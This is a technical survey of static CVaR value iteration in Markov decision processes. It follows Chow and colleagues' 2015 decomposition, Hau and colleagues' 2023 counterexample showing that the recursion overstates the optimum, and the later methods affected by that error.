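In s1, the agent plays safe at levels below 0.6 and gambles above. In s2, the value is 10 at every level. One more update gives the value at the start, from which the run enters each state with probability 0.5. At α = 0.25, the adversary doubles the probability of s1, which makes it certain and raises the level there to 0.5. The agent plays safe and the value is 0. At α = 0.9, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 1.11. It applies this multiplier to s2, which leaves s1 with a multiplier of 0.89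 and a level of 0.8. The agent now gambles, and the value is 0.444 × 25 + 0.556 × 10 ≈ 16.7. The same table gives both values, which are the true optimal CVaRs for their levels.

To act on the finished table, the agent needs the best action for each pair (s,y) and the adversary's multipliers for that action. It starts with y = α, takes the best action, sees which state s′ comes next and multiplies y by ξ(s′). It then looks up the action for the new pair. Two runs can reach the same state with different levels, so the policy depends on the history, although the agent stores only y in addition to the current state. Godbout and Durand call this policy the history-dependent policy that the risk-dependent policy "induces" for a given α.

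### Contraction and convexity

Chow and colleagues correctly prove two properties of the update. First, the update is a contraction. Like the running-total recursion, it shrinks the difference between any two tables to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single limit. This holds because the changed probabilities add up to 1 whatever the multipliers are, and taking the minimum and then the maximum cannot increase the difference. At γ = 0.95, about 135 updates reduce the initial error by a factor of 1,000.

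The second property concerns the shape of y·V(s,y) as a function of y. Let z(s′) = yξ(s′) be the risk level in the next state. Multiplying the update by y gives

$$y\,V_{\text{new}}(s,y)=\max_a\ \min_{z}\ \sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[z(s')\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\, z(s')\,V\big(s',z(s')\big)\Big],$$

with every z(s′) between 0 and 1 and their average, Σp(s′|s,a)z(s′), equal to y. The old table now enters only through products of the form z·V(s′,z). If these are convex in z, the adversary minimises a sum of convex functions under linear constraints, just as it does for a fixed policy.

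The new table has the same property. Averaging the adversary's best choices of z for two values of y gives a choice that is allowed at the average y. By convexity, its result is no higher than the average of the two minimums, so the minimum is convex in y. The agent's choice of action preserves this because the maximum of convex functions is convex. If y·V is convex for the initial table, as it is for a table of zeros, it therefore stays convex for every later table.

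Convexity makes the update practical to compute. A convex piecewise linear function equals the maximum of the lines that extend its pieces. In s1, for example, y·V is the larger of 0 and 100y − 60. The adversary can therefore choose a level and a number for each next state, with the number on or above each of that state's lines, to minimise the weighted sum of the numbers. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably. If y·V were not convex, the solver could stop at a local minimum above the global one and so overstate the value.

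The algorithm still has to solve such a problem for every state, level and action in every update. Stanko and Macek, in *Risk-averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), called this the "only flaw" of the method, which they considered unsuitable for large state spaces.

### Interpolation on a logarithmic grid

A computer can store V only at finitely many levels. Between two neighbouring grid points, Chow and colleagues draw a straight line through the values of y·V and divide by y to recover V:

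$$I_s[V](y)=y_iV(s,y_i)+\frac{y_{i+1}V(s,y_{i+1})-y_iV(s,y_i)}{y_{i+1}-y_i}\,(y-y_i).$$

The 2015 value iteration interpolates y·V because y·CVaR_y is piecewise linear in y for any return with finitely many possible values. The interpolation is exact if the grid contains the points where the linear pieces meet. With grid points at 0, 0.6 and 1 in state s1, the line between 0.6 and 1 gives y·V = 20 at y = 0.8, so V = 25, which is correct. Interpolating V directly would give 20, halfway between its values of 0 at y = 0.6 and 40 at y = 1. It could also destroy the convexity that the linear programmes depend on.

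When the grid has no point at a corner, the interpolated value is too high, since a line between two points of a convex function never lies below the function. With grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1, the line gives y·V = 8 at y = 0.6, so the computed V is 13.3 instead of 0. The interpolated value is therefore optimistic. It overstates rewards or, in Chow and colleagues' version, understates costs, though they call it "a conservative estimate".

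Dividing by y turns a slight error in y·V into a large error in V when y is near 0, so the grid has to be finest there. Chow and colleagues place one point at 0 and space the rest so that each is θ times the one before. The slope of y·V is no larger in magnitude than the largest possible return, so the interpolation error in y·V between y_i and θy_i is at most proportional to (θ − 1)y_i. Since y is at least y_i, dividing by it leaves an error in V at most proportional to θ − 1 at every level.

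This argument does not cover the interval between 0 and the first positive grid point y₂. For that interval, Chow and colleagues require V(s,y₂) to be within ε of the worst-case value V(s,0). If a state violates this condition during the computation, the algorithm adds points below y₂. The new points lie on a line that the table already uses, so nothing has to be recomputed. If costs are bounded, the algorithm adds only finitely many points.

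Theorem 7 of the paper combines the two sources of error. Writing V̂ for the limit that the algorithm reaches on the grid, the claimed bound in rewards is

$$0\ \le\ \hat V(s_0,\alpha)-\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z^\pi]\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,O\big((\theta-1)+\varepsilon\big).$$

Stopping after n updates adds an error of order γⁿ/(1 − γ). The bound goes to zero as θ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, but it can be loose on a practical grid. Chow and colleagues' experiment used 21 points with ε = 0.1, θ = 2.067 and γ = 0.95, so γ/(1 − γ) is 19. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the bound would be about 22, which is more than the average cost of a successful run in that experiment. The highest grid points are 1, 0.48, 0.23 and 0.11, and the lowest positive one is about one in a million, so most of the grid covers levels far below those a user would normally choose.

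### The claim of optimality

According to Theorem 4, the limit of the exact update is the best static CVaR for every state and risk level. Contraction guarantees only that this limit exists, and interpolation only approximates it. According to Theorem 5, the policy read from the table is optimal among all history-dependent policies. If correct, these results and the error bound of Theorem 7 would make it possible to solve the original problem to any desired accuracy.

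They also promised it for every α at once, since the table has a separate entry V(s₀,α) for each α. When a reviewer asked why the experiment used the unusual value α = 0.11, Chow and colleagues replied that it was one of the grid points and had no special meaning. For α = 0.1 one could interpolate between the neighbouring levels or add a point to the grid. Godbout and Durand call covering every α at once a "massive advantage" over the running-total method, although they went on to prove that no single risk-dependent policy can do this in general.

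The proof of Theorem 4 has to connect the update with the decomposition theorem. Suppose that the table already holds the best CVaR for the rest of the run from each next state. Leaving out the immediate reward and the discount factor, the update for a given action computes

$$\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\ \max_{\pi}\mathrm{CVaR}_{y\xi(s')}\big[Z^\pi\mid s'\big].$$

By the decomposition theorem, the best static CVaR after that action is

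$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\ \mathrm{CVaR}_{y\xi(s')}\big[Z^\pi\mid s'\big].$$

Hau and colleagues point out that Chow and colleagues treat the two expressions as equal, which moves the search over policies outside the adversary's choice. In the first expression, the agent knows ξ, and therefore its new risk level, before it chooses how to continue. In the second, it must commit to one policy before the adversary picks the worst ξ for that policy. Knowing ξ cannot hurt the agent, so the first expression is always at least as large as the second. The proof works only if the two are equal in every MDP, and the two-state example shows that they are not.

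Theorems 5 and 7 both depend on this equality. Without it, refining the grid still brings V̂ closer to the limit of the exact update, but that limit may be higher than any policy's CVaR.

The reviewers seem to have had no doubts about the main result. One called the paper technically sound. Another asked for proof sketches in the main text, since the proofs were all in a supplement, and suggested claiming only that the algorithm would "approximate" globally optimal policies, not compute them. The published version adopts that wording. But the reviewer was concerned about interpolation error, which a finer grid can remove. As late as 2019, Stanko and Macek wrote that the algorithm could find "an approximate global optimum in any MDP".

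### Risk aversion as robustness to a wrong model

Chow and colleagues listed another result as the first of their two contributions. The adversary in the dual formula is a mathematical device, but one can also read its changes to the probabilities as errors in the agent's model. Suppose that at each step t, the true transition probabilities are the modelled ones times a factor δ_t, and that along every possible path the product of these factors is at most η. Chow and colleagues state that the lowest expected return under such errors is the static CVaR at level 1/η:

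$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}[Z]=\min_{\delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta}[Z].$$

An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.5 also guards against any errors with a budget of 2. Such errors could double the probability of one transition on a path, or raise the probabilities of two transitions by 41% each. The usual robust MDP allows the worst error at every step independently, which corresponds to nested CVaR. If each error can be a factor of 2, ten steps of errors could multiply the probability of a path by 1,024. Static CVaR is far less pessimistic because the errors along a path share one budget.

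The result follows almost directly from the dual formula. The product of the factors along a path is the multiplier for the whole path, which the dual formula limits to at most 1/α = η. To prove the other direction, one has to split an arbitrary multiplier for whole paths into one factor per step.

Such a split generally needs factors that depend on the history, but Chow and colleagues let δ_t depend only on the step, the current state, the action and the next state. The equality can therefore fail. In the earlier variation on the two-state example, the agent may lose 100 before it enters s1. If it always gambles in s1, its CVaR at α = 0.7 is −13.7. To push the expected return that low, the adversary must leave the gamble's odds unchanged after the loss, because both outcomes then belong to the worst 70%. Without the loss, it must make the gamble certain to fail. An adversary that has to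 change the odds in s1 the same way in both cases can only lower the expected return to −12.9. The equality holds if the factors may depend on the whole history.

It is less clear whether real modelling errors stay within such a budget. A reviewer found the limit on the product unintuitive and asked whether it occurs in realistic settings or merely helps the mathematics. Chow and colleagues replied by pointing to earlier work by Mannor and others, in which independent random errors lead to a limit on the number of errors along a path. They conceded that their own budget still needed a rigorous link to a statistical model of parameter uncertainty.

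### The grid-world experiment

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated vehicle crossing a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, which leaves 3,312 states. Each move has a cost of 1 and takes the vehicle to a chosen neighbouring cell out of four, but with probability 0.05 it goes to a random neighbour instead. Hitting an obstacle has a cost of 40 and ends the run. With 21 risk levels and four actions per state, updating the table once requires solving about 278,000 adversary problems. They solved several in each call to the solver, and the whole computation took about two hours. They considered their method the most practical then available for this kind of problem.

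As α decreased, the planned path passed further from the obstacles and grew slightly longer. To test robustness, Chow and colleagues computed two policies on the original map, one for α = 1, which ignores risk, and one for α = 0.11. They then made 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle moved to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times per map.

| | α = 1 | α = 0.11 |
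|---|---|---|
| Failed runs out of 400 | Over 120 | 5 |
| Mean cost of successful runs | 18.137 | 18.878 |

The cautious policy cut the failure rate from over 30% to about 1%, and raised the discounted cost of successful runs by only 4%, from 18.1 to 18.9. The detour was longer than this increase suggests, because at γ = 0.95 even an endless path has a discounted cost of no more than 20. The increase corresponds to about ten extra moves on a path of just under fifty.

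The robustness theorem does not explain this outcome, because it covers only errors that multiply existing probabilities, and such errors cannot make an impossible event possible. Moving an obstacle into a free cell can, since the vehicle could enter that cell on the original map without crashing. The policy for α = 0.11 probably did well on the altered maps because it stayed away from obstacles in general.

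The experiment also does not test whether the policy is optimal. It compares a cautious policy with one that ignores risk, and many suboptimal policies that keep their distance from obstacles would also have done better than the one that ignores risk. Chow and colleagues did not report the CVaR of the simulated costs next to the value in the table, a comparison that could have revealed an error in the table. They also did not compare the policy with an optimal one found by another method, such as the running-total method on a smaller map.

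## The 2023 counterexample

### How the result came about

By April 2023 the 2015 paper by Chow and colleagues had about 280 citations, and its recursion was widely used in reinforcement learning. That month Hau, Delage and colleagues released a technical report, *On Dynamic Program Decompositions of Static Risk Measures* (2023), with a counterexample small enough to check by hand. In the acknowledgements they thank Yinlam Chow, the 2015 paper's first author, for mentioning that the CVaR decomposition might have a duality gap. When one player maximises and the other minimises, the duality gap is the difference between the result when the maximiser chooses first and the result when the minimiser does. Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, one of the report's four authors, had written papers on CVaR with Chow in 2014 and 2018, both based on the primal formula.

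Hau and colleagues wrote the 2015 argument as a chain of equations and put two question marks over the equals sign where the agent's maximisation and the adversary's minimisation swap order. This swap makes dynamic programming possible because it lets the agent respond to weights it already knows. Once the weights are fixed, the sum has a separate term for each state, so the agent can maximise each term on its own.

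### The two-state example at α = 0.5

In the two-state example, the agent in s1 chooses between the gamble (−50 with probability 0.4, otherwise 100) and a certain reward of 0, while s2 gives a reward of 10. Let ζ be the adversary's weight on s1, so that s2 has weight 1 − ζ. Each state has probability 0.5, so at α = 0.5 the constraint ζ ≤ 0.5/α allows any ζ from 0 to 1, and the risk level in s1 is 0.5ζ/0.5 = ζ.

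If the agent gambles and ζ is at most 0.4, the worst fraction ζ of the gamble consists only of losses. Its CVaR is −50, and the weighted sum is

$$-50\,\zeta+10\,(1-\zeta)=10-60\,\zeta .$$

If ζ is above 0.4, the worst fraction contains all the losses and some wins, with probability ζ − 0.4. The CVaR of the gamble times its weight is then 0.4 × (−50) + (ζ − 0.4) × 100 = 100ζ − 60, and the sum is

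$$100\,\zeta-60+10\,(1-\zeta)=90\,\zeta-50 .$$

The two lines cross at ζ = 0.4, and the larger one applies on each side. Writing θ for the weighted sum under a given plan,

$$\theta_{\text{gamble}}(\zeta)=\max(10-60\,\zeta,\;90\,\zeta-50),\qquad \theta_{\text{safe}}(\zeta)=10-10\,\zeta .$$

| Weight ζ on s1 | Gamble | Safe action | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
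| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The static CVaR of each plan is the lowest value in its column, −14 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action, so the best the agent can do is 0. One can confirm this value without the decomposition, because half of all runs under the safe plan return 0 and the other half return 10.

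The recursion takes the larger value in each row, then minimises over ζ. As ζ increases, the line for the safe action falls and the upper line for the gamble rises, so the larger value is lowest where they meet. Setting 10 − 10ζ equal to 90ζ − 50 gives ζ = 0.6 and a value of 4, which no policy achieves.

The table V is correct at s1. The error arises in the update for the start state, where the adversary chooses the risk level at s1 before the agent has committed to an action there.

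### The order of moves

If the agent were certain to play safe, the adversary would put all the weight on s1 and bring the value down to 0. In the recursion, the adversary stops at 0.6 because more weight on s1 also raises the risk level there. Above 0.6 the agent would switch to the gamble, and at ζ = 1 the sum would be 40. The recursion thus lets the agent play safe at low weights and gamble at high weights. A real policy must choose one action in s1, because the weights are only a device for computing an average and the agent never observes them.

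That the second player has the advantage is a general fact about such problems. For any policy π and any weights ζ,

$$\min_{\zeta'}\theta_{\pi}(\zeta')\;\le\;\theta_{\pi}(\zeta)\;\le\;\max_{\pi'}\theta_{\pi'}(\zeta).$$

Choosing the best π on the left and the worst ζ on the right shows that the max-min value never exceeds the min-max value. The two are equal when the problem has a saddle point, a policy and a set of weights that are each the best response to the other. In the conference version of their paper, Hau and colleagues describe the mistake as assuming that such a point exists. The example has none. The worst weight for the safe action is 1, but the best response to that weight is the gamble. The worst weight for the gamble is 0.4, and the best response to that weight is the safe action.

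The recursion gives a value of 10 − 3/α for every α between 0.3 and 0.8, which is too high throughout that range. At α = 0.7, for example, it gives 5.7, while the best plan achieves 2.9. The error is largest at α = 0.5. Outside the range the recursion is exact, so a test at α = 0.25 or α = 0.9 would not have revealed the error.

### Why flipping a coin does not help

In an ordinary zero-sum game, the player who moves first can remove this disadvantage by randomising. The same trick seems to work here. If the agent gambled with probability 0.1 and the sum were the corresponding average of the two columns, then for every weight from 0.4 upwards it would be

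$$0.1\,(90\,\zeta-50)+0.9\,(10-10\,\zeta)=4 ,$$

and lower weights would give more. The agent could then guarantee exactly the 4 that the recursion promises.

But the CVaR of a randomised policy is not the average of the columns. The coin is one more source of luck, and the adversary may also shift probability towards the runs in which the coin chose the gamble and the gamble lost. If the agent gambles with probability d, its return is −50 with probability 0.2d, 0 with probability 0.5(1 − d), 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3d. The worst half contains all the runs that return −50 or 0, and runs that return 10 with probability 0.3d. The static CVaR is therefore

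$$\frac{0.2d\times(-50)+0.3d\times 10}{0.5}=-14\,d .$$

Gambling one time in ten gives −1.4, and the best choice is never to gamble. Hau and colleagues use the convexity of CVaR in such mixtures to draw the same conclusion in general.

### A wrong value with a possibly correct policy

At ζ = 0.6 the risk level in s1 is 0.6, where the gamble and the safe action both have a CVaR of exactly 0, so the recursion ranks them equally. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of the safe action follows the optimal policy, although its true CVaR is 0, not 4. Choosing the gamble instead gives −14.

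The tie is necessary, because in a one-step problem of this kind the recursion's value can be wrong only where actions tie. If one action in each state were strictly better than the others at the adversary's final weights, the same actions would still be best after any small change in the weights. These weights would then be a local minimum of the weighted sum for the policy that takes those actions. Since that sum is convex, the minimum would also be global, and the recursion's value would be the policy's true CVaR.

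Hau and colleagues give a second example to show that the algorithm can choose the wrong policy as well as overestimate the value. The tied actions do not always include an optimal one, so no tie-breaking rule can guarantee the optimal policy.

### An action that the recursion never chooses

The example again has two equally likely start states. State s2 pays 200, and s1 offers three actions:

| Action in s1 | Rewards |
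|---|---|
| a1, a large gamble | −600 with probability 0.25, 600 with probability 0.75 |
| a2, a safe action | 0 |
| a3, a moderate gamble | −100 or 400, with probability 0.5 each |

The rewards of a1 are reconstructed from the published results. Hau and colleagues set M, the size of the large gamble's payoffs, to 600. At that setting, the reconstructed rewards reproduce the paper's values at α = 0.5 and all its thresholds between actions.

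At α = 0.5 the risk level in s1 again equals its weight ζ. The same steps as before give

$$\begin{aligned}\theta_{a_1}(\zeta)&=\max(200-800\,\zeta,\;400\,\zeta-100),\\ \theta_{a_2}(\zeta)&=200-200\,\zeta,\\ \theta_{a_3}(\zeta)&=\max(200-300\,\zeta,\;200\,\zeta-50).\end{aligned}$$

| Weight ζ on s1 | a1 | a2 | a3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 150 | 125 | 150 |
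| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Lowest value | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The recursion gives a value of 100, at ζ = 0.5, and a tie between a1 and a2. Both actions have a true static CVaR of 0. The optimal action is a3, with a CVaR of 50, but no tie-breaking rule can select it because it is not among the tied actions.

Averaging the worst half of runs directly confirms these numbers. With a3, that half has probability 0.25 from runs that return −100 and another 0.25 from runs that return 200, so the average is (−25 + 50)/0.5 = 50. With a1, it has probability 0.125 from runs that return −600 and 0.375 from runs that return 200, so the average is (−75 + 75)/0.5 = 0. With a2, every run in the worst half returns 0, so the average is also 0.

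Apart from the tie at ζ = 0, a3 is never the largest entry in a row. It does tolerably well whatever the weights are, while a2 does badly at high weights and a1 at moderately low ones. This makes a3 useful to an agent that must commit before the adversary moves, but not to one that moves second, since that agent can always pick the best action for the weights it sees. Likewise, in the level-by-level comparison in s1, the safe action has the highest CVaR at every level below 0.5 and the large gamble at every level above, so a table of best actions in s1 has no entry for a3.

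The running-total method does find it. With a target of 200, the average shortfall is 100 under a1, 100 under a2 and 75 under a3. The agent therefore picks a3, and the primal formula gives 200 − 75/0.5 = 50. The agent compares all three actions against one target, which it chooses as part of its own maximisation.

### The risk levels affected

The true CVaRs of the three plans and the value from the recursion vary with α as follows:

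| α | Recursion | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −300 | 0 | −100 |
| 0.3 | 33.3 | −133.3 | 0 | −50 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.65 | 123.1 | 61.5 | 46.2 | 84.6 |
| 0.7 | 128.6 | 100 | 57.1 | 92.9 |
| 0.8 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 75 | 118.8 |

The safe action is optimal for α below 0.375, the moderate gamble for α between 0.375 and 0.6875, and the large gamble for α above 0.6875. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives the same thresholds. The recursion overstates the optimal value for every α between 0.25 and 0.75. Throughout this range, the adversary keeps the level in s1 at 0.5, where a1 and a2 tie.

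Hau and colleagues break the tie in favour of a1, the large gamble. Their agent therefore chooses wrongly for α between 0.25 and 0.6875. Up to 0.625, a1 is the worst of the three actions, although the safe action is equally bad above 0.5. An agent that broke ties in favour of a2 would choose wrongly between 0.375 and 0.75. Both rules fail between 0.375 and 0.6875, where a3 is optimal.

The value in the row for α = 0.3 can mislead a user who wants protection against the worst 30% of runs. It implies that those runs average 33.3, but under a1 they would average −133.3. The safe action guarantees that no run ends below 0.

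### No limit on the loss

The loss can be as large as one likes. Suppose that a1 pays −M or M with the same probabilities as before. Its CVaR in s1 at level 0.5 stays at 0, since the losses and the wins within the worst half of its outcomes are equally likely and cancel. The tie with a2 therefore remains, and the recursion still gives 100 at α = 0.5. But the true static CVaR of a1 is

$$\frac{0.125\times(-M)+0.375\times 200}{0.5}=150-\frac M4 .$$

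At α = 0.5, a1 is worth 0 for M = 600 and −2,350 for M = 10,000. The moderate gamble is worth 50 in both cases, so it is better than a1 whenever M exceeds 400, the condition Hau and colleagues state.

This unbounded loss depends on how the agent breaks the tie, because with the safe action it would lose only 50. In practice, small errors in the table or the solver may determine which action it takes. The value is 100 for every M, so it does not indicate how large the loss can be.

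### Any level strictly between 0 and 1

Someone who works with α = 0.05 might take comfort from the thresholds above, but they depend on the probabilities in the example. Hau and colleagues widen the range in which the algorithm fails by increasing M or by making s2 more likely. Let p be the probability of s1, and keep M = 600. The best actions in s1 at each risk level do not depend on p, so the recursion still never chooses a3. Comparing the true CVaRs of the three plans shows that a3 is the only optimal action when

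$$0.75\,p<\alpha<1-0.625\,p .$$

With p = 0.5, these are the thresholds of 0.375 and 0.6875. With p = 0.1, the range runs from 0.075 to 0.9375, and as p approaches 0 it grows to include every level strictly between 0 and 1. If s1's probability and α are both 0.05, the numbers are the same as in the original case. The recursion gives 100, a1 and a2 are worth 0, and a3 is worth 50.

At high α, the example works only if s1 is rare, which makes the error smaller. At α = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the recursion overstates the optimum by 5.6, and either of the tied actions is 5.6 worse than a3. A larger M again increases the loss from a1. The recursion is guaranteed to be correct in every MDP only at α = 0 and α = 1. At α = 1 the adversary cannot change any probability, and at α = 0 the risk level stays at 0 whatever the adversary does, so in both cases the agent has no changing risk level to react to.

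### Why a finer grid does not help

The two-state example separates the interpolation error, which a finer grid reduces, from the error due to the exchange. With α = 0.5 and a grid in s1 that has only the levels 0 and 1, the recursion gives 10. Adding a level at 0.5 lowers the value to 5. The grid from Chow and colleagues' vehicle experiment, with 1 and 0.48 as its two highest levels, would give 5.2.

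Interpolation is exact on a grid with points at 0, 0.6 and 1, which gives 4, and adding more points does not change the result. Refinement therefore removes only the part of the error above 4. The conference abstract accordingly calls the decompositions "inherently suboptimal regardless of the discretization level". The same happens in the three-action example, which has a corner at 0.5 and gives 100 on any grid that includes that point.

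More updates do not help either, because the examples last one step and the exact recursion reaches its final answer after one pass through the start. With small changes, the examples also fit the setting of Chow and colleagues, which has a fixed initial state, an infinite horizon and discounting. Godbout and Durand add an initial state with a single action, from which the run moves to s1 or s2 at random. After the reward, the run can enter a final state that gives no reward forever. Every return then arrives one step later, so discounting multiplies both the true optimum and the recursion's value by γ. In the two-state example, the true optimum stays 0 and the recursion's value becomes 4γ.

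### What remains of the 2015 results

Hau and colleagues say their result contradicts Theorems 5 and 7 of the 2015 paper, which cover the optimality of the policy and the error bound. Theorem 4, on the optimality of the value, also fails, because the exact update converges to 4γ in one example, where the best CVaR is 0, and to 100γ in the other, where the best CVaR is 50γ.

The proofs of contraction and convexity and the interpolation analysis do not use the exchange, so these results still hold. The risk-level decomposition also remains correct. In both examples it gives the right value for every fixed plan, and the error appears only when the agent optimises.

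Half of Theorem 7 survives too, because the computed value V̂ is still never below the optimum:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z^\pi]\;\le\;V(s_0,\alpha)\;\le\;\hat V(s_0,\alpha).$$

Hau and colleagues derive the first inequality for one step, from the fact that moving second cannot hurt the agent. It extends to longer problems by working backwards. Suppose that at the next step every entry of the table is at least the best CVaR for its state and level. Take any deterministic policy whose first action in s is a, and let Z be its return from s onwards and Z′ the part of that return after the first reward. Leaving out discounting, the decomposition theorem gives

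$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{CVaR}_y[Z\mid s]&=\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\Big[r(s,a,s')+\mathrm{CVaR}_{y\xi(s')}[Z'\mid s']\Big]\\&\le\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\Big[r(s,a,s')+V\big(s',y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

The update computes the last expression for action a and then takes the largest value over all actions, so the new entry is at least as large. Randomised policies need no separate argument, because none of them beats the best deterministic policy. The second inequality holds because interpolation can only raise the value.

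An upper bound like this can show that a policy is optimal or close to it, provided the policy's true CVaR is calculated separately. In the two-state example at α = 0.25, the recursion gives 0 and the safe plan achieves 0, so the plan is optimal. At α = 0.5 the bound is 4, which shows only that the safe plan is within 4 of the optimum. In the three-action example at α = 0.5, the optimal plan falls 50 short of the bound, so the bound alone cannot rule out a better plan.

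A cautious user needs a lower bound on the CVaR of the chosen policy to know how bad the worst runs could be on average. The recursion instead gives an upper bound on the CVaR of the best policy, and the policy it selects may do far worse, so the bound provides no assurance about risk.

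## Methods built on the 2015 equation and the status of their guarantees

Godbout and Durand describe the 2015 value iteration as the basis for many later developments, and at least five groups had built on it by 2023. The counterexample refutes any theorem that a method finds the optimal policy if the proof relies on exchanging the maximum and minimum. The computed value is still an upper bound on the best CVaR (a lower bound in papers that minimise costs). Averaging the worst outcomes from many runs of the finished policy also still estimates that policy's true CVaR, regardless of which theorem led to the policy.

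### Faster updates and learning from samples

To remove the linear programmes from the 2015 algorithm, Stanko and Macek used the fact that the slope of y·CVaR_y is the VaR at level y. A convex, piecewise linear function y·V(s,y) can therefore be read as a distribution of returns. Each slope is a possible return, and the length of the piece with that slope is its probability. To update an action, their algorithm converts the stored function of each next state into such a distribution, mixes the distributions using the transition probabilities, and converts the mixture back into a function. Because the outcomes in each state are already sorted, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of transitions and grid points.

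A plain Python program converged in under 20 minutes on a map of 40 by 60 cells with 21 risk levels. Chow and colleagues had needed about two hours and a commercial solver, though their map was somewhat larger.

The step that Stanko and Macek borrowed is the maximisation, in which the table keeps, at every level, the value of whichever action is best there. Their reading of the table as a distribution makes the resulting error easy to see. In state s1 of the two-state example, y·V is the larger of 0 and 100y − 60, so its slope is 0 up to a level of 0.6 and 100 above it. That corresponds to a return of 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4. No policy in s1 has this distribution, because only the gamble can win 100, and it also loses 50 with probability 0.4. Mixing in the runs through s2 gives the following probabilities for the whole problem:

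| Return | −50 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble in s1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Safe action in s1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distribution read from the table | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The worst half of the last row averages (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.5 = 4, which is the recursion's wrong value. The fast procedure solves the adversary's problem correctly, so it reproduces the error. Hau and colleagues state that their counterexample contradicts the optimality of the accelerated algorithm. The speed-up is unaffected and is also useful for evaluating a fixed policy, where there is no maximisation.

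Stanko and Macek also proposed CVaR Q-learning, for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities. For each state, action and level, the agent stores one estimate of the VaR and one of the CVaR. After each observed transition, it updates both estimates towards the distribution read from the next state, again with the best action at each level. They wrote that they had no proof of convergence.

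Stanko and Macek's agent uses the finished table by tracking a target instead of a risk level. It starts with the VaR of the best first action as its target, updates the target as in Bäuerle and Ott's running-total method, and picks the action with the smallest average shortfall. Stanko and Macek prove that this rule never lowers the CVaR of a stationary policy if the agent knows that policy's return distributions. The proof starts from the primal formula, so the counterexample does not affect it. But the theorem does not apply if the distributions in the table belong to no policy, which is possible. Stanko and Macek called the rule a heuristic for a different reason, that a grid gives only approximate distributions, and they considered it consistent in the limit.

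The heuristic can still do better than the actions stored in the table, but it has no guarantee. In the three-action example at α = 0.5, an exact table gives a target of 200, which leads the agent to pick a3, the optimal action that the recursion never chooses. In the two-state example at α = 0.79, however, the table gives a target of 10, so the agent takes the safe action and achieves a CVaR of 3.7, while the gamble would achieve 5.1.

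Stanko and Macek trained the Q-learning agent for 10,000 episodes on a map of 10 by 15 cells and reported that it learned the optimal policies for several risk levels. They supported this with the agent's paths and, for α = 0.1, histograms of 10,000 simulated runs under ordinary and CVaR Q-learning. Such histograms can show that one agent has fewer disasters than the other, but showing that a policy is optimal requires the true optimum from another method. Stanko and Macek suggested a comparison with Bäuerle and Ott's method as future work, which would have exposed the error on a suitable small problem.

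They also trained a neural-network version on images of a frozen lake, where taking the shortcut carries about a 15% chance of falling through the ice. The network learned both the shortcut, which is better on average, and the safe detour. Because there are only two sensible routes, the experiment tests whether the agent responds to risk at all, and that does not depend on the refuted theorem.

### Safety analysis and vehicle motion planning

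Chapman and co-authors used the recursion in 2019 for safety analysis, which identifies the starting states from which a system can keep the risk of harm acceptably low. According to Hau and colleagues, Chapman's group adopted the 2015 result unchanged to justify a dynamic programme. Hau and colleagues list the 2019 paper among those whose "claimed or hypothesized optimality" they refute, but they also credit it and a 2022 paper by the same group with hinting that the decomposition might not be optimal. The doubt was therefore in print four years before anyone published a counterexample, yet others still stated optimality as a theorem in 2022.

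An overestimate is a particular problem for safety analysis because it can make an unsafe starting state look safe. Suppose that a starting state counts as safe if some policy keeps the average of the worst half of runs at 2 or more. In the two-state example, the recursion gives 4, so the state would be classed as safe, although no policy does better than 0. Because the computed value is an upper bound, it can reliably show only that a state is unsafe, which it does when it falls below the limit.

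Jin and co-authors (2019) applied the recursion to motion planning for automated vehicles, an application that Hau and colleagues say their result affects. The planned manoeuvres may still be good, but we cannot conclude that from the computed value.

### Planning with an uncertain model

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) extends the method to agents that are unsure which MDP they are in. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent starts with a probability for each possible model and revises these probabilities as it observes transitions. A low total return can come from bad luck within a model or from a model that is worse than expected, and a policy that maximises the CVaR of the total return guards against both. This protection comes from applying CVaR to the return over all models and involves no exchange.

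Rigter and his co-authors look for such a policy by treating the problem as a game between the agent and an adversary who perturbs the probabilities. They solve the game approximately by combining Bayesian optimisation with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations and explores the promising ones further. The borrowed step appears in Rigter's thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (April 2023), which defines V(s,y) as the best CVaR at level y and computes it with the 2015 equation. Hau and colleagues released their counterexample the same month.

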